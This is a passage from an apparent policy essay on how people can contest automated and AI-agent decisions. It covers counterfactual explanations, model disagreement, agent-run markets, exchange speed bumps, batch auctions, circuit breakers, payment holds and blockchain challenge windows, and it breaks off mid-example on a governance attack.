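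Other common methods have the same weakness. LIME uses a simpler model to approximate the original near one person's case, showing which factors pushed the result up or down. A loan applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd but shows only that the model estimates some probability wrongly for cases near hers. The error may be too small to change any decision. A method called Anchors finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. If those conditions clash with a good reason for approval, the model decides some similar case wrongly, though not necessarily hers.

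These arguments also depend on the applicant's intuition being right, and Freiesleben and colleagues give examples where it would be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income sometimes comes with irregular cash flow, which makes repayment less certain.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, asking only for evidence good enough to start a review, not to overturn the decision. Some counterfactuals are strong evidence by that standard. If an employer's model would have offered an applicant an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has strong grounds to demand a review. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision is accurate, so the two papers conflict less than they appear to.

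The right counterfactual is hard to get. A model might reject a non-white woman, a white woman and a non-white man, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. An employer who chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out those that reveal discrimination and truthfully tell the non-white woman that a PhD would have got her the interview.

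Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The number must be limited because repeated queries can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit after personality tests counted against him when he applied for low-skill service jobs. Behm had bipolar disorder. Job reports showed that it had not affected his work, but he might not have realised that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the model and the law. This would help, but it would also remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive.

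### Evidence that carries more weight

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. If a person can prove that the organisation used a false figure and that the true one changes the model's output, the organisation can defend its decision only by disputing its own model. For Martin, the Michigan claimant, entering her true weekly earnings would have removed the mismatch that the software treated as fraud.

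People need to see the data to find such errors, and they need to be able to run the model with the correction to show that an error mattered. Huang and Grote make a similar point using the example of a mortgage applicant whose file contains the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might happen to reveal the error, but asking her to check the file would be easier for the bank and more reliable.

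A person can also produce relevant evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might have handwritten notes and a version history showing how the essay developed. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model with additional evidence is never expected to make more wrong decisions than a model without it, if both make the best possible use of their information. But an organisation rarely has a second model that can use a student's notes, so somebody has to read them and judge how much they matter.

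The most novel proposal is to look at whether equally good models disagree. Building a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. A lender could make different choices, train 100 models on the same data by the same process, and obtain similar overall accuracy from all of them. Suppose that 35 would approve a particular applicant and 65 would refuse her. The correct answer, given her data, must be one or the other. If it is approval, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, 35 are. A model chosen at random from this group therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. In symbols, if *q* is the share of models that would approve,

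**chance of error ≥ min(q, 1 − q)**

The bound is only 1% for an applicant whom 99 of the 100 models would refuse, so the calculation identifies the applicants whose results depend most on arbitrary choices. It assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, but the formula alone does not support this. The smaller of two shares cannot exceed 50%, so the bound can never show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. The bound is also 35% whether 65% of the models would approve an applicant or 65% would refuse. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to review a decision, or to put it on hold during the review, than to reverse it. A lender could agree in advance to have a person review every refusal with a bound above, say, 20%.

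Producing this evidence costs money, because the lender must train many models that all meet its standards, and letting customers test the models may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest means little without such evidence, and that organisations should perhaps not automate decisions if they cannot properly support challenges to them. They also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to much of this, partly because it guarantees the right to express a view and requires organisations to minimise errors. A court might accept this reading, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not go so far, and a customer cannot yet count on receiving the results of 100 models.

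### When nobody made the decision

All of these rights depend on someone having to respond, whether that is the organisation that controlled the data, the one that used the AI system, or the platform that closed the account. The *SCHUFA* judgment shows that courts can look beyond the organisation that formally made the decision. If 30 landlords refuse a tenant because they all rely on the same agency's score, she can challenge the score.

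Suppose a woman applies for 30 flats, and each landlord uses an AI agent that avoids applicants whom other agents have recently refused. The first agent refuses her only because it has just let the flat. The second treats that refusal as a bad sign, the third sees two refusals, and by the end of the day all 30 have turned her down. No agency scored her, and no agent had false information, since each correctly recorded that others had refused her. She might bring 30 challenges under the GDPR if the refusals are significant enough, but after she had waited a month for replies, most of the flats would probably be occupied. If one landlord reconsidered, the next agent she applied to could still find the other 29 refusals on record.

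Prices can be even harder to challenge. If sellers' agents adjust to one another until everyone in a district pays 5% more for heating oil, the sellers may not have made a decision about any individual household or used its personal data. Competition law generally requires an agreement or other coordination between sellers, and software that has only learned to follow rivals' prices may not meet that requirement. Even if a household could prove how much more it paid, there might be no one legally required to reply.

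Dignum and colleagues model an appeal as a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the system, who must keep giving reasons until one side has no stronger argument left. Their representative speaks for an organisation that uses an algorithm. A market of many agents has no such representative, so the law would have to appoint one.

### Who should bring the challenge, and who should answer it

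Participants in the holiday rental study wanted to clear up their own cases first, but thought challenging the system would be more feasible if they acted together. One imagined forming a consortium if enough people got the same letter. Comparing cases could also reveal a pattern that a single refusal would not show, and some participants thought this would especially help people who knew little about AI and had nobody to turn to.

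A group claim makes small losses worth pursuing. If 50,000 households each overpay by £8, nobody will spend £100 on a lawyer, but a joint claim for £400,000 could pay for one. But the claim will still fail if no seller broke a legal duty. Group claims also tend to pay out late, as the Michigan settlement did.

Giving associations standing in their own name would let a tenants' union or consumer group act before enough injured people had found one another. The GDPR already lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. The EU's platform-to-business regulation lets associations go to court to stop platforms from breaking certain duties to the businesses that sell through them, such as the duty to give reasons for suspending a seller. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the Council's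 omnibus position would repeal parts of that regulation. An association has its own priorities and a limited budget, so it may ignore an unusual case. Like an individual, it also needs someone to bring a challenge against.

Requiring the market operator to answer complaints would supply that person. The company running the rental site in the example did not refuse the tenant, but it wrote the rule that lets agents see earlier refusals, and it holds the records that could show how one refusal became 30. The law could require the company to reply to a well-supported complaint by a fixed date, explain how the outcome arose, and either change the rule or give reasons for keeping it. The company could also hide the tenant's earlier refusals at once, which would help her more than 30 appeals would.

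Operators would object that they should not have to answer for what thousands of independent agents do. That is a good argument against making them pay for every loss, but a weaker one against making them account for rules that only they can change. Operators would have to protect the agents' confidential strategies when they disclose records. An operator that earns a fee on every transaction may be reluctant to find fault with its own market, so complainants would need to be able to go to a regulator or court if the operator's answer is poor. Some markets have no operator, such as those where agents trade through open software that no company runs. A regulator would have to investigate those itself.

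The operator's duty should come first, because group claims and associations both need someone to respond. Associations are the most likely to use this duty well, since they can collect enough cases to show that an outcome is not one person's bad luck. Group claims are most useful for recovering money once an operator or seller has broken a duty, including this new one. A complaint threshold, such as 200 people with the same outcome, would keep the work manageable, but it would exclude the tenant with 30 refusals because she is only one person. The threshold would need an exception for anyone who loses access to something essential, such as housing or a bank account.

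## Slowing or pausing a whole market

The operator of a market can change how fast it runs, as well as answer complaints about outcomes that nobody decided. Stock exchanges have long done this, with pacing rules that range from delays of less than a thousandth of a second to halts that last until the next day. The shortest delays make trading machines more equal to one another but don't help people, who need at least a few minutes to work out what has happened and decide what to do.

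### Why continuous trading rewards speed

Most exchanges run a continuous *order book*, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Market makers, firms that earn money by standing ready to trade, leave offers in the book for investors to accept. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 when public news raises their value to $10.10. Her computer sends a message to cancel the offer. Three other firms see the same news at the same moment, and their computers send orders to buy. If all four are equally fast, each has a one-in-four chance of arriving first, so the market maker has a 75% chance of losing $90 to a firm with the same information she had.

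Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for speed races between trading firms. An exchange that handles orders one at a time must put one firm first, even when several react simultaneously. Market makers cover what they expect to lose in these races by widening the *spread*, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so ordinary investors pay for it.

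A firm that is slightly faster than its rivals wins far more than its share of races, so every firm has to keep spending on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm spends to avoid losing, although all of them would save money if none spent.

### What the races cost

Ordinary trading records show who got the shares but not who tried and failed, so for years nobody could count the races between traders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted them using data that Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained every message, including failed attempts, about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in total. The researchers counted a race when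 at least two traders went for the same quote at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance alone would have produced between one and four. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the average was 79. One share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

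The average race was worth only about £2, and some winners lost money. Six firms won 82% of the races. In races, four of them took five times as much from other traders' quotes as others took from theirs, and much of it came from firms outside the top six. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They estimate that eliminating races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the spread, by 17%. They also estimate that races in shares worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

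The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange more than a decade ago, so it is only a rough guide to the cost today. Outsiders cannot easily update it. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) points out that the public data feed of CME, the large Chicago futures exchange, omits the failed attempts that reveal a race.

These findings partly support both sides of the argument about whether fast traders rig the market. The cost is too small for a household to worry about, but it adds up to billions for a few firms, which gives them a reason to defend the existing rule. As with autodeleveraging, a saver whose pension fund paid the extra 50p could challenge only the exchange's rule, and she would need evidence that only a regulator could get.

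### Speed bumps

A *speed bump* delays every incoming order by the same short time. The American exchange IEX uses the best-known one. According to IEX's *The Speed Bump*, orders pass through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays their arrival at the trading computer by 350 microseconds. The coil was 38 miles long until the exchange moved its data centre in 2024.

Suppose an investor has left an order with IEX to sell at the midpoint of the market's best prices, currently $10.00. The price then jumps to $10.10 on other exchanges, and a fast trader sends an order to buy from the investor at $10.00. While that order travels through the coil, IEX receives the new prices without a delay and moves the investor's order to $10.10, so the trader's order arrives too late to buy at the old price.

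The protection works because the exchange itself changes the order's price. A market maker who sets her own price has to send any cancellation through the same coil as the traders racing her. They are all delayed by 350 microseconds, so whoever is fastest still wins.

Rivals objected that a delay would leave investors trading on outdated prices, but the American market regulator, the SEC (2016), approved IEX as a national exchange and required other trading venues to honour its slightly delayed prices. The law firm Parker Poe (2016) reported that the regulator's staff would treat any delay under a millisecond as too small to matter. IEX's *Boxes and Lines* cites research by an SEC economist, Edwin Hu, who found that after IEX became an exchange, trading quality improved for the shares in which it already had a large part of the trading. IEX has an interest in publicising that result, and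 the study cannot easily separate the effect of the delay from that of the exchange's other features.

IEX now wants to use the same idea for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price. Its new venue will also be able to cancel or reprice market makers' offers on their behalf. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had argued that cancelling quotes would harm investors, and it sued to stop the plan. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026 and found substantial evidence that such races discourage market makers in options. OCC (2026) has since announced that it will clear and settle the new exchange's trades.

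The ban on trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere helps slower exchanges get orders, but it may end. The SEC proposed rescinding it in June 2026, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Without the ban, other venues could ignore a better price at IEX.

### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a larger change. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once in a *batch auction* with a single price. Orders stay hidden until the interval ends. Here is the earlier example again, with the market maker too slow to cancel:

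| Order | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker sells | 1,000 | $10.01 or more |
| Firm A buys | 600 | $10.10 or less |
| Firm B buys | 1,000 | $10.09 or less |
| Firm C buys | 1,000 | $10.09 or less |

At $10.10, buyers want only 600 of the 1,000 shares. At $10.09 they want 2,600, so the exchange can sell all 1,000 at that price. Firm A gets its 600 because it bid more. Firms B and C tied, so they get 200 each, regardless of which sent its order first. All three pay $10.09. Because the firms competed by offering the market maker a better price, she loses $10 instead of $90.

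She would also usually have time to cancel. If one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another, its advantage matters only when news arrives during one 100-microsecond slice of the interval, just before the cutoff. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that happens one time in 1,000.

There is less evidence about how such auctions work in practice. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches. Auctions one second apart produced nearly the same trades and prices, while auctions one minute apart made price crashes significantly less severe. Traders would probably send different orders if they had to wait a minute, and this method cannot show the effect of that change.

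Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite in March 2020, replacing batch auctions with continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer then more than doubled and spreads narrowed. But Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, and the change coincided with the start of the pandemic, which disrupted markets everywhere. Taiwan's auctions had also been about five seconds apart, fifty times the interval in the American proposal. The episode suggests that slow batches can make trading more expensive, but it provides little evidence about batches a tenth of a second apart.

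### Price bands and market-wide halts

Unlike speed bumps and batches, which operate all the time, circuit breakers operate only when prices move unusually far. American exchanges have one kind for individual shares and another for the whole market. Both took their present form in 2013.

For an individual share, the exchanges calculate the average price over the previous five minutes and set a *price band* around it. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and it doubles for the last 25 minutes of the day. If the average is $100, nobody may trade below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer falls to $95 and no one takes it, buyers have 15 seconds to accept all the offers at that price. If they don't, every exchange stops trading the share for five minutes, and trading reopens with an auction.

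The band moves with the average, so it catches sudden falls better than steady ones. A share that lost 1% every minute would be only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it would generally stay inside the band while losing a quarter of its value in half an hour.

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its level at the previous day's close:

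| Fall since previous close | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The first threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not reach the second threshold on any of them. A working group of the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, though, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

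### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The older American rules failed on 6 May 2010. Share prices had already fallen because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm a large fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As high-speed trading firms passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the software sold faster.

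Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The market looked busy, but few of these firms wanted to keep what they bought. The futures fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27 pm.

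One second later, CME's software detected that the next trades would push the price too far and stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, though a single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The fund's software kept selling until about 2:51 pm, even as the market recovered, which suggests that its selling alone did not cause the collapse. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. People still disagree about how much he contributed to it.

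Meanwhile, individual shares kept trading and many kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from what the securities had been worth moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by 3 pm. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time did not trigger because, after 2:30 pm, it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest point.

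The five-second pause stopped a loop in which selling created volume and volume created more selling, and it gave new offers to buy time to build up before the next trade. A pause can therefore help even when, as here, it is far too short for anyone to deliberate, if the trouble comes from machines reacting to one another.

When prices moved beyond preset limits that afternoon, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading, and staff had to check whether the prices were real before restarting them. This was sensible for each firm, but the market stayed open while they checked, so the remaining sellers found almost no buyers. A common halt stops every firm's machines from trading while staff make these checks.

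### How long people need

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to an expected signal. Reading a one-page notice takes about a minute, and agreeing on a response with colleagues takes several more. IEX has described its delay as a thousandth of the time it takes to blink.

| Interval | Length | What a person could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest winning margin in a London race | 5–10 microseconds | Nothing | Measured in 2015 |
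| IEX speed bump | 350 microseconds | Nothing | In use |
| Batch auction | 0.1 seconds | Nothing | Proposed; Taiwan used much longer intervals |
| CME's futures pause | 5 seconds | Notice that trading has stopped | Used in the 2010 crash |
| Pause in one share | 5 minutes | Read the news and make a call | In use |
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Agree on a decision with others | In use; four halts in March 2020 |

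A 15-minute halt is about 2.6 million times as long as IEX's delay. Speed bumps and batch auctions are worth considering as ways to get investors a fairer price, but neither gives anyone a chance to object.

Even a 15-minute halt is no substitute for an appeal, because it doesn't reverse earlier trades. It doesn't help a trader whose position a machine closed a second before the halt began, but it does help with decisions that machines have yet to make. A fund manager can withdraw an order that no longer makes sense, and a broker can ask the exchange whether a strange price is a mistake. The exchange can also look for a fault, although people outside it have no right to demand this.

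### Objections to halts

Someone who expects the market to close after a 7% fall has a good reason to sell at 6%. If enough people do so, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. The country's new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 4 January the market reached both thresholds, the second only minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

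Chinese investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the episode doesn't show how much the rule contributed. But the thresholds were badly placed. They were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had to sell quickly or risk waiting until the next day. The second American threshold is six points beyond the first and brings only another 15-minute halt. The four halts of March 2020 did not start a similar rush. A designer worried about rushes should therefore leave a wide gap after the first halt and avoid closing the market for the day except in extreme cases.

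Halts also stop people from selling when they have to. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares may have to raise cash by a deadline, and a fund may owe money to customers who are leaving. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in 471 individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) a total of 1,278 times. Some funds traded while shares they held were paused, and others were paused while the shares they held traded, so investors had trouble working out what the funds were worth.

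The usual reply is that people who sell in a panic often get terrible prices. Those who sold for a penny in 2010 would have done much better to wait five minutes for an auction with more buyers. That reply is less convincing for someone whose lender will sell everything they own at the deadline. It would be fairer to extend deadlines for posting cash by the length of the halt, so that the pause applies to people's obligations as well as their trades.

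Traders can also avoid a slowdown or pause by trading elsewhere. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but rival exchanges continued and orders could move to them. American regulators responded by requiring every exchange to pause trading in a share at the same time, and market-wide halts also apply to share-index futures. Such rules work where one country's regulators cover most of the trading.

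Cryptocurrency has no common halt of this kind. If one exchange had stopped alone during the price shock of October 2025, its customers would have watched prices fall elsewhere without being able to close their positions. Some traders faced much the same problem that day, when their interfaces froze while the exchanges' software kept liquidating positions. An exchange that halts alone should therefore at least stop its forced sales while customers are locked out.

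### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Central banks have begun to ask whether AI traders need similar rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents might respond alike to the same events and so make a crisis worse. She asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce a rule, and said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

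The Bank of England is helping to build a simulation that could inform an answer. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the project on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will look for conditions that make the models' choices move together, study what happens under stress, and try interventions. The project has not yet published results.

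Such a simulation could test one risk that the 2010 crash did not. If thousands of agents use similar models, they may all reach the same conclusion during a halt and try to sell when the market reopens. The simulation would be less useful for learning what people would do with the extra time. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared language models with people in the same experimental market and found that the models behaved differently. Those models are now old, but a newer one would still need to be compared with real traders before anyone relied on it in their place.

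The timing of a halt may also be harder to get right. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the views of experts from finance and technology, who do not speak for the Bank. They distinguished trouble that spreads within minutes after an AI provider fails from trouble that builds up gradually as many firms make similar errors. When errors build up gradually, no single firm may notice anything wrong, and prices might never move fast enough to trigger a circuit breaker. A regulator would have to compare firms' decisions to find the problem.

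In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for circuit breakers in markets where AI agents trade with one another. The triggers would include sharp price changes, a rapid rise in transactions between agents and one group taking an unusual share of resources. A mild alarm would raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents could act. A serious one would pause all non-essential activity until someone had found the cause and, if necessary, contained it. Nobody has tested this scheme in a working market.

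For example, the tiers could apply to a market for holiday bookings in which agents normally send 1,000 offers a second. Above 3,000, the operator would charge a penny per offer. Above 10,000, it would limit each agent to one offer a second. If average prices moved by 20% in ten minutes, it would stop everything except bookings for people who need a room that night. The first two measures slow the agents down, which may be enough to break a loop like the one in 2010, but only the third gives the agents' owners time to intervene.

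But fifteen minutes might not be enough for them. Trading firms pay staff to watch the market, while someone whose agent books holidays may be asleep or at work. She might read the alert three hours later and find that her agent has already resumed bargaining. In consumer markets, the operator could reopen trading quickly but leave each agent off until its owner confirms it should continue. That would protect people who need time without holding up those who are ready. Some owners would miss good offers while they were away, so owners should be able to choose in advance which purchases their agents may resume.

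A circuit breaker of this sort would also miss the tenant whom 30 landlords' agents refused in one day, because 30 refusals among thousands of applications would hardly change the volume of activity and would not move prices. An operator could add a trigger for individuals, such as a pause on sharing an applicant's earlier refusals once they have received five in an hour. The operator would need trials to find the right number, since some applicants fail every landlord's ordinary checks.

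Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of the oversight system secret from the agents so that the agents could not game it. Secrecy would also reduce the rush before a threshold, because nobody would know where it was. But it would make halts much harder to contest, because a seller who lost a day's trade could not tell whether the operator had applied its rule correctly or had stopped the market to help a favoured customer. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds and accept some risk of a rush. An operator of an agent market could publish the kinds of events that cause a halt and how long each halt can last, but keep the exact numbers private. It could then disclose those numbers to a regulator at once and to everyone affected soon afterwards.

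## Delaying individual transactions and rule changes

An institution can postpone the moment when a single transaction or rule change becomes final while its systems keep running at full speed, whereas a market-wide halt stops everyone. Shops, banks and blockchains already use such delays.

### Letting buyers change their minds

People in the EU who buy something online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, as Out-Law's *‘Withdrawal button’ rule set to impact e-commerce in the EU* explains. For goods, the 14 days run from delivery. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer normally pays to send the goods back. The sale takes effect immediately, so the right doesn't delay the transaction.

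For the buyer, withdrawing is better than appealing because she doesn't have to persuade anyone. With no reviewer involved, challenge time is only as long as she takes to notice a problem and cancel. Sellers have also had to provide a prominent online withdrawal function since 19 June 2026, according to De Smedt in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The buyer uses it to withdraw and then confirms. Heywood notes in *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* that the duty covers sellers anywhere in the world who target EU consumers. It is too early to know whether more people now cancel. The function should help people who couldn't find out how to cancel, but not someone who hasn't noticed that her AI agent bought the wrong thing.

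Mondaq lists exceptions to the right, including made-to-order goods, perishable goods and certain hotel bookings. A hotel, for example, can't resell a room once the night has passed. The right is therefore often missing where a purchase soon can't be undone, including for many of the holiday bookings that AI agents might make.

### Holding suspicious payments

A bank transfer is harder to undo than a purchase because the recipient can move the money within minutes. In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. British banks recorded 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, according to Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*.

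Since 30 October 2024, British banks have had more time to investigate such payments before sending them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the banks, explains the power in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order. An unusual payment is a reason to look further but isn't in itself suspicious. The bank may use the time only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police, and it must send the payment as soon as it is satisfied.

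The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Tuesday that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them. The FCA expects that banks will probably need staff whom customers can talk to. But a customer can't end the delay just by insisting, and may lose a lot while waiting. Under this rule, the bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a buyer losing a house because the deposit arrived on Friday.

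Nobody has measured how much fraud the power prevents. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, examined a separate rule requiring banks to refund victims and did not cover the delay power. Banks told the evaluators that they were freezing and questioning more payments, but gave no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. The overall trend also depends on the counting method. Frontier Economics found that losses fell by £73 million a year after the refund rule began, while UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a 19% rise in this type of fraud in 2025. Frontier Economics counted frauds by the date of the payment, and UK Finance by the date the bank closed the claim.

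Time alone may not help victims much. About 15% of these scams take more than six months to come to light, so a four-day delay won't be enough for those victims to realise the truth by themselves. Someone has to use the delay to convince them, and victims don't always cooperate. FF News reports that in the romance frauds the FCA reviewed, where the criminal pretends to be in love with the victim, 42% of victims hid the real reason for a payment when asked.

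GASA's *APP Scams and Fraud* argues for moving the delay from the sending bank to the receiving bank, which should be able to hold suspicious money for up to four business days. The receiving bank can see whether an account has started collecting transfers from strangers, and this evidence doesn't depend on the victim's honesty. But an honest shopkeeper would then have to wait for money that customers had already sent.

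In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 or more to people and small firms, whether or not the transfer looks suspicious. The payer could cancel for any reason during that hour, and payments to merchants would be exempt. Transfers above the threshold account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the rule would spare small payments and still cover nearly all the losses. The delay would also interrupt the fraudster's pressure on the victim, unless the fraudster stayed on the phone.

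The public may accept some waiting. In the British Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of adults said they were happy with "slight delays" if these kept their payments secure. This is better evidence that people would accept a delay of an hour than one of four days, and they may be less patient when the delay holds up a real payment, such as one for a house.

### Waiting for someone to prove an error

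Blockchains make the delay part of the software. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in agreement, and a *smart contract* is a program on it that runs automatically. Ethereum, a large blockchain, has limited capacity, so *rollups* process transactions elsewhere and record the results on Ethereum in batches. An *optimistic rollup* treats each batch as valid unless someone proves an error in time. The process, which *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) outlines, works roughly like this:

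1. An operator processes a batch of transactions on its own computers. It posts the data and the claimed result to Ethereum and puts down a deposit.
2. A smart contract on Ethereum accepts the result provisionally. Customers can keep trading within the rollup but can't yet move money out to Ethereum on the strength of that result.
3. For about seven days, anyone can rerun the transactions and compare the results.
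4. If a challenger gets a different result, the two sides take turns narrowing down where they disagree. Halving the disputed part each time reduces a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds, and the contract checks that step itself.
5. If the operator was wrong, the contract cancels the result and typically takes the deposit. If nobody proves an error in time, the result becomes final.

Suppose a dishonest operator posts a result that gives it $10 million of its customers' money. It can't withdraw the money for a week, so one person who reruns the batch and disputes the result can prevent the theft. *Dave* (2024) proposes a procedure for such disputes and makes it a security requirement that one honest participant be enough.

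A computer doesn't need a week to check a batch. The window is so long because an attacker might keep the challenger's messages out of Ethereum until time runs out. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) points out that the attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with time. If the chance of keeping a message out of one block of transactions is *p*, independently each time, the chance of keeping it out of *n* blocks in a row is

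**pⁿ**

Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour. Even an attacker with a 99% chance of keeping a message out of each block has only a 5% chance of blocking it for an hour and almost no chance of blocking it for a day. A dispute needs several messages, but this risk alone would hardly justify a seven-day delay.

The window is also long to guard against a worse attack, in which someone gains enough control of Ethereum to decide which blocks count. In that case *p* is 1, and waiting achieves nothing by itself. People would have to notice the attack, agree on a response and switch to a version of the blockchain that excludes the attacker. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the Ethereum community widely accepts that such an attack couldn't last more than seven days without prompting this response, and the major optimistic rollups chose their windows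 accordingly. The length therefore rests on a shared judgement, not a measurement, of how fast people can organise, even though computers do the checking. Fox, Pai and Resnick (2023), in *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions*, suggest that a blockchain where messages were harder to block could offer the same security with a shorter window.

Waiting costs honest customers money. At 5% annual interest, a week's delay on $10,000 costs about $9.60. Some firms will advance the money for a fee, which they can do safely if they have rerun the transactions themselves. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* describes the risk that attackers could post more false results than anyone can check, which would make the waiting period ineffective. Attackers would lose a deposit for each false result, so this would be expensive but not impossible.

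Other rollups avoid the wait by attaching to each batch a mathematical proof that Ethereum checks before accepting the result. That is better where such a proof is possible, but a benefits agency couldn't prove a tenant's earnings this way if the employer had reported them wrongly. Both kinds of rollup check only that the operator followed the program, so someone who thinks the program treats her unfairly needs to change its rules.

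### Time locks on rule changes

Many blockchain projects let people change the rules by voting on new code with tokens, which they can usually buy. A *time lock* is a smart contract that delays an approved change for a fixed period, perhaps two days. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money during the delay if the project allows quick withdrawals. The rules may also give someone the power to cancel the change before it takes effect.

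Beanstalk, a project that issued a cryptocurrency meant to stay close to one dollar, had an emergency procedure that let a change take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it, according to Halborn's *Explained*. In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals and waited a day. One appeared to be a donation to Ukraine, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), but hidden code would transfer the project's assets to the attacker.

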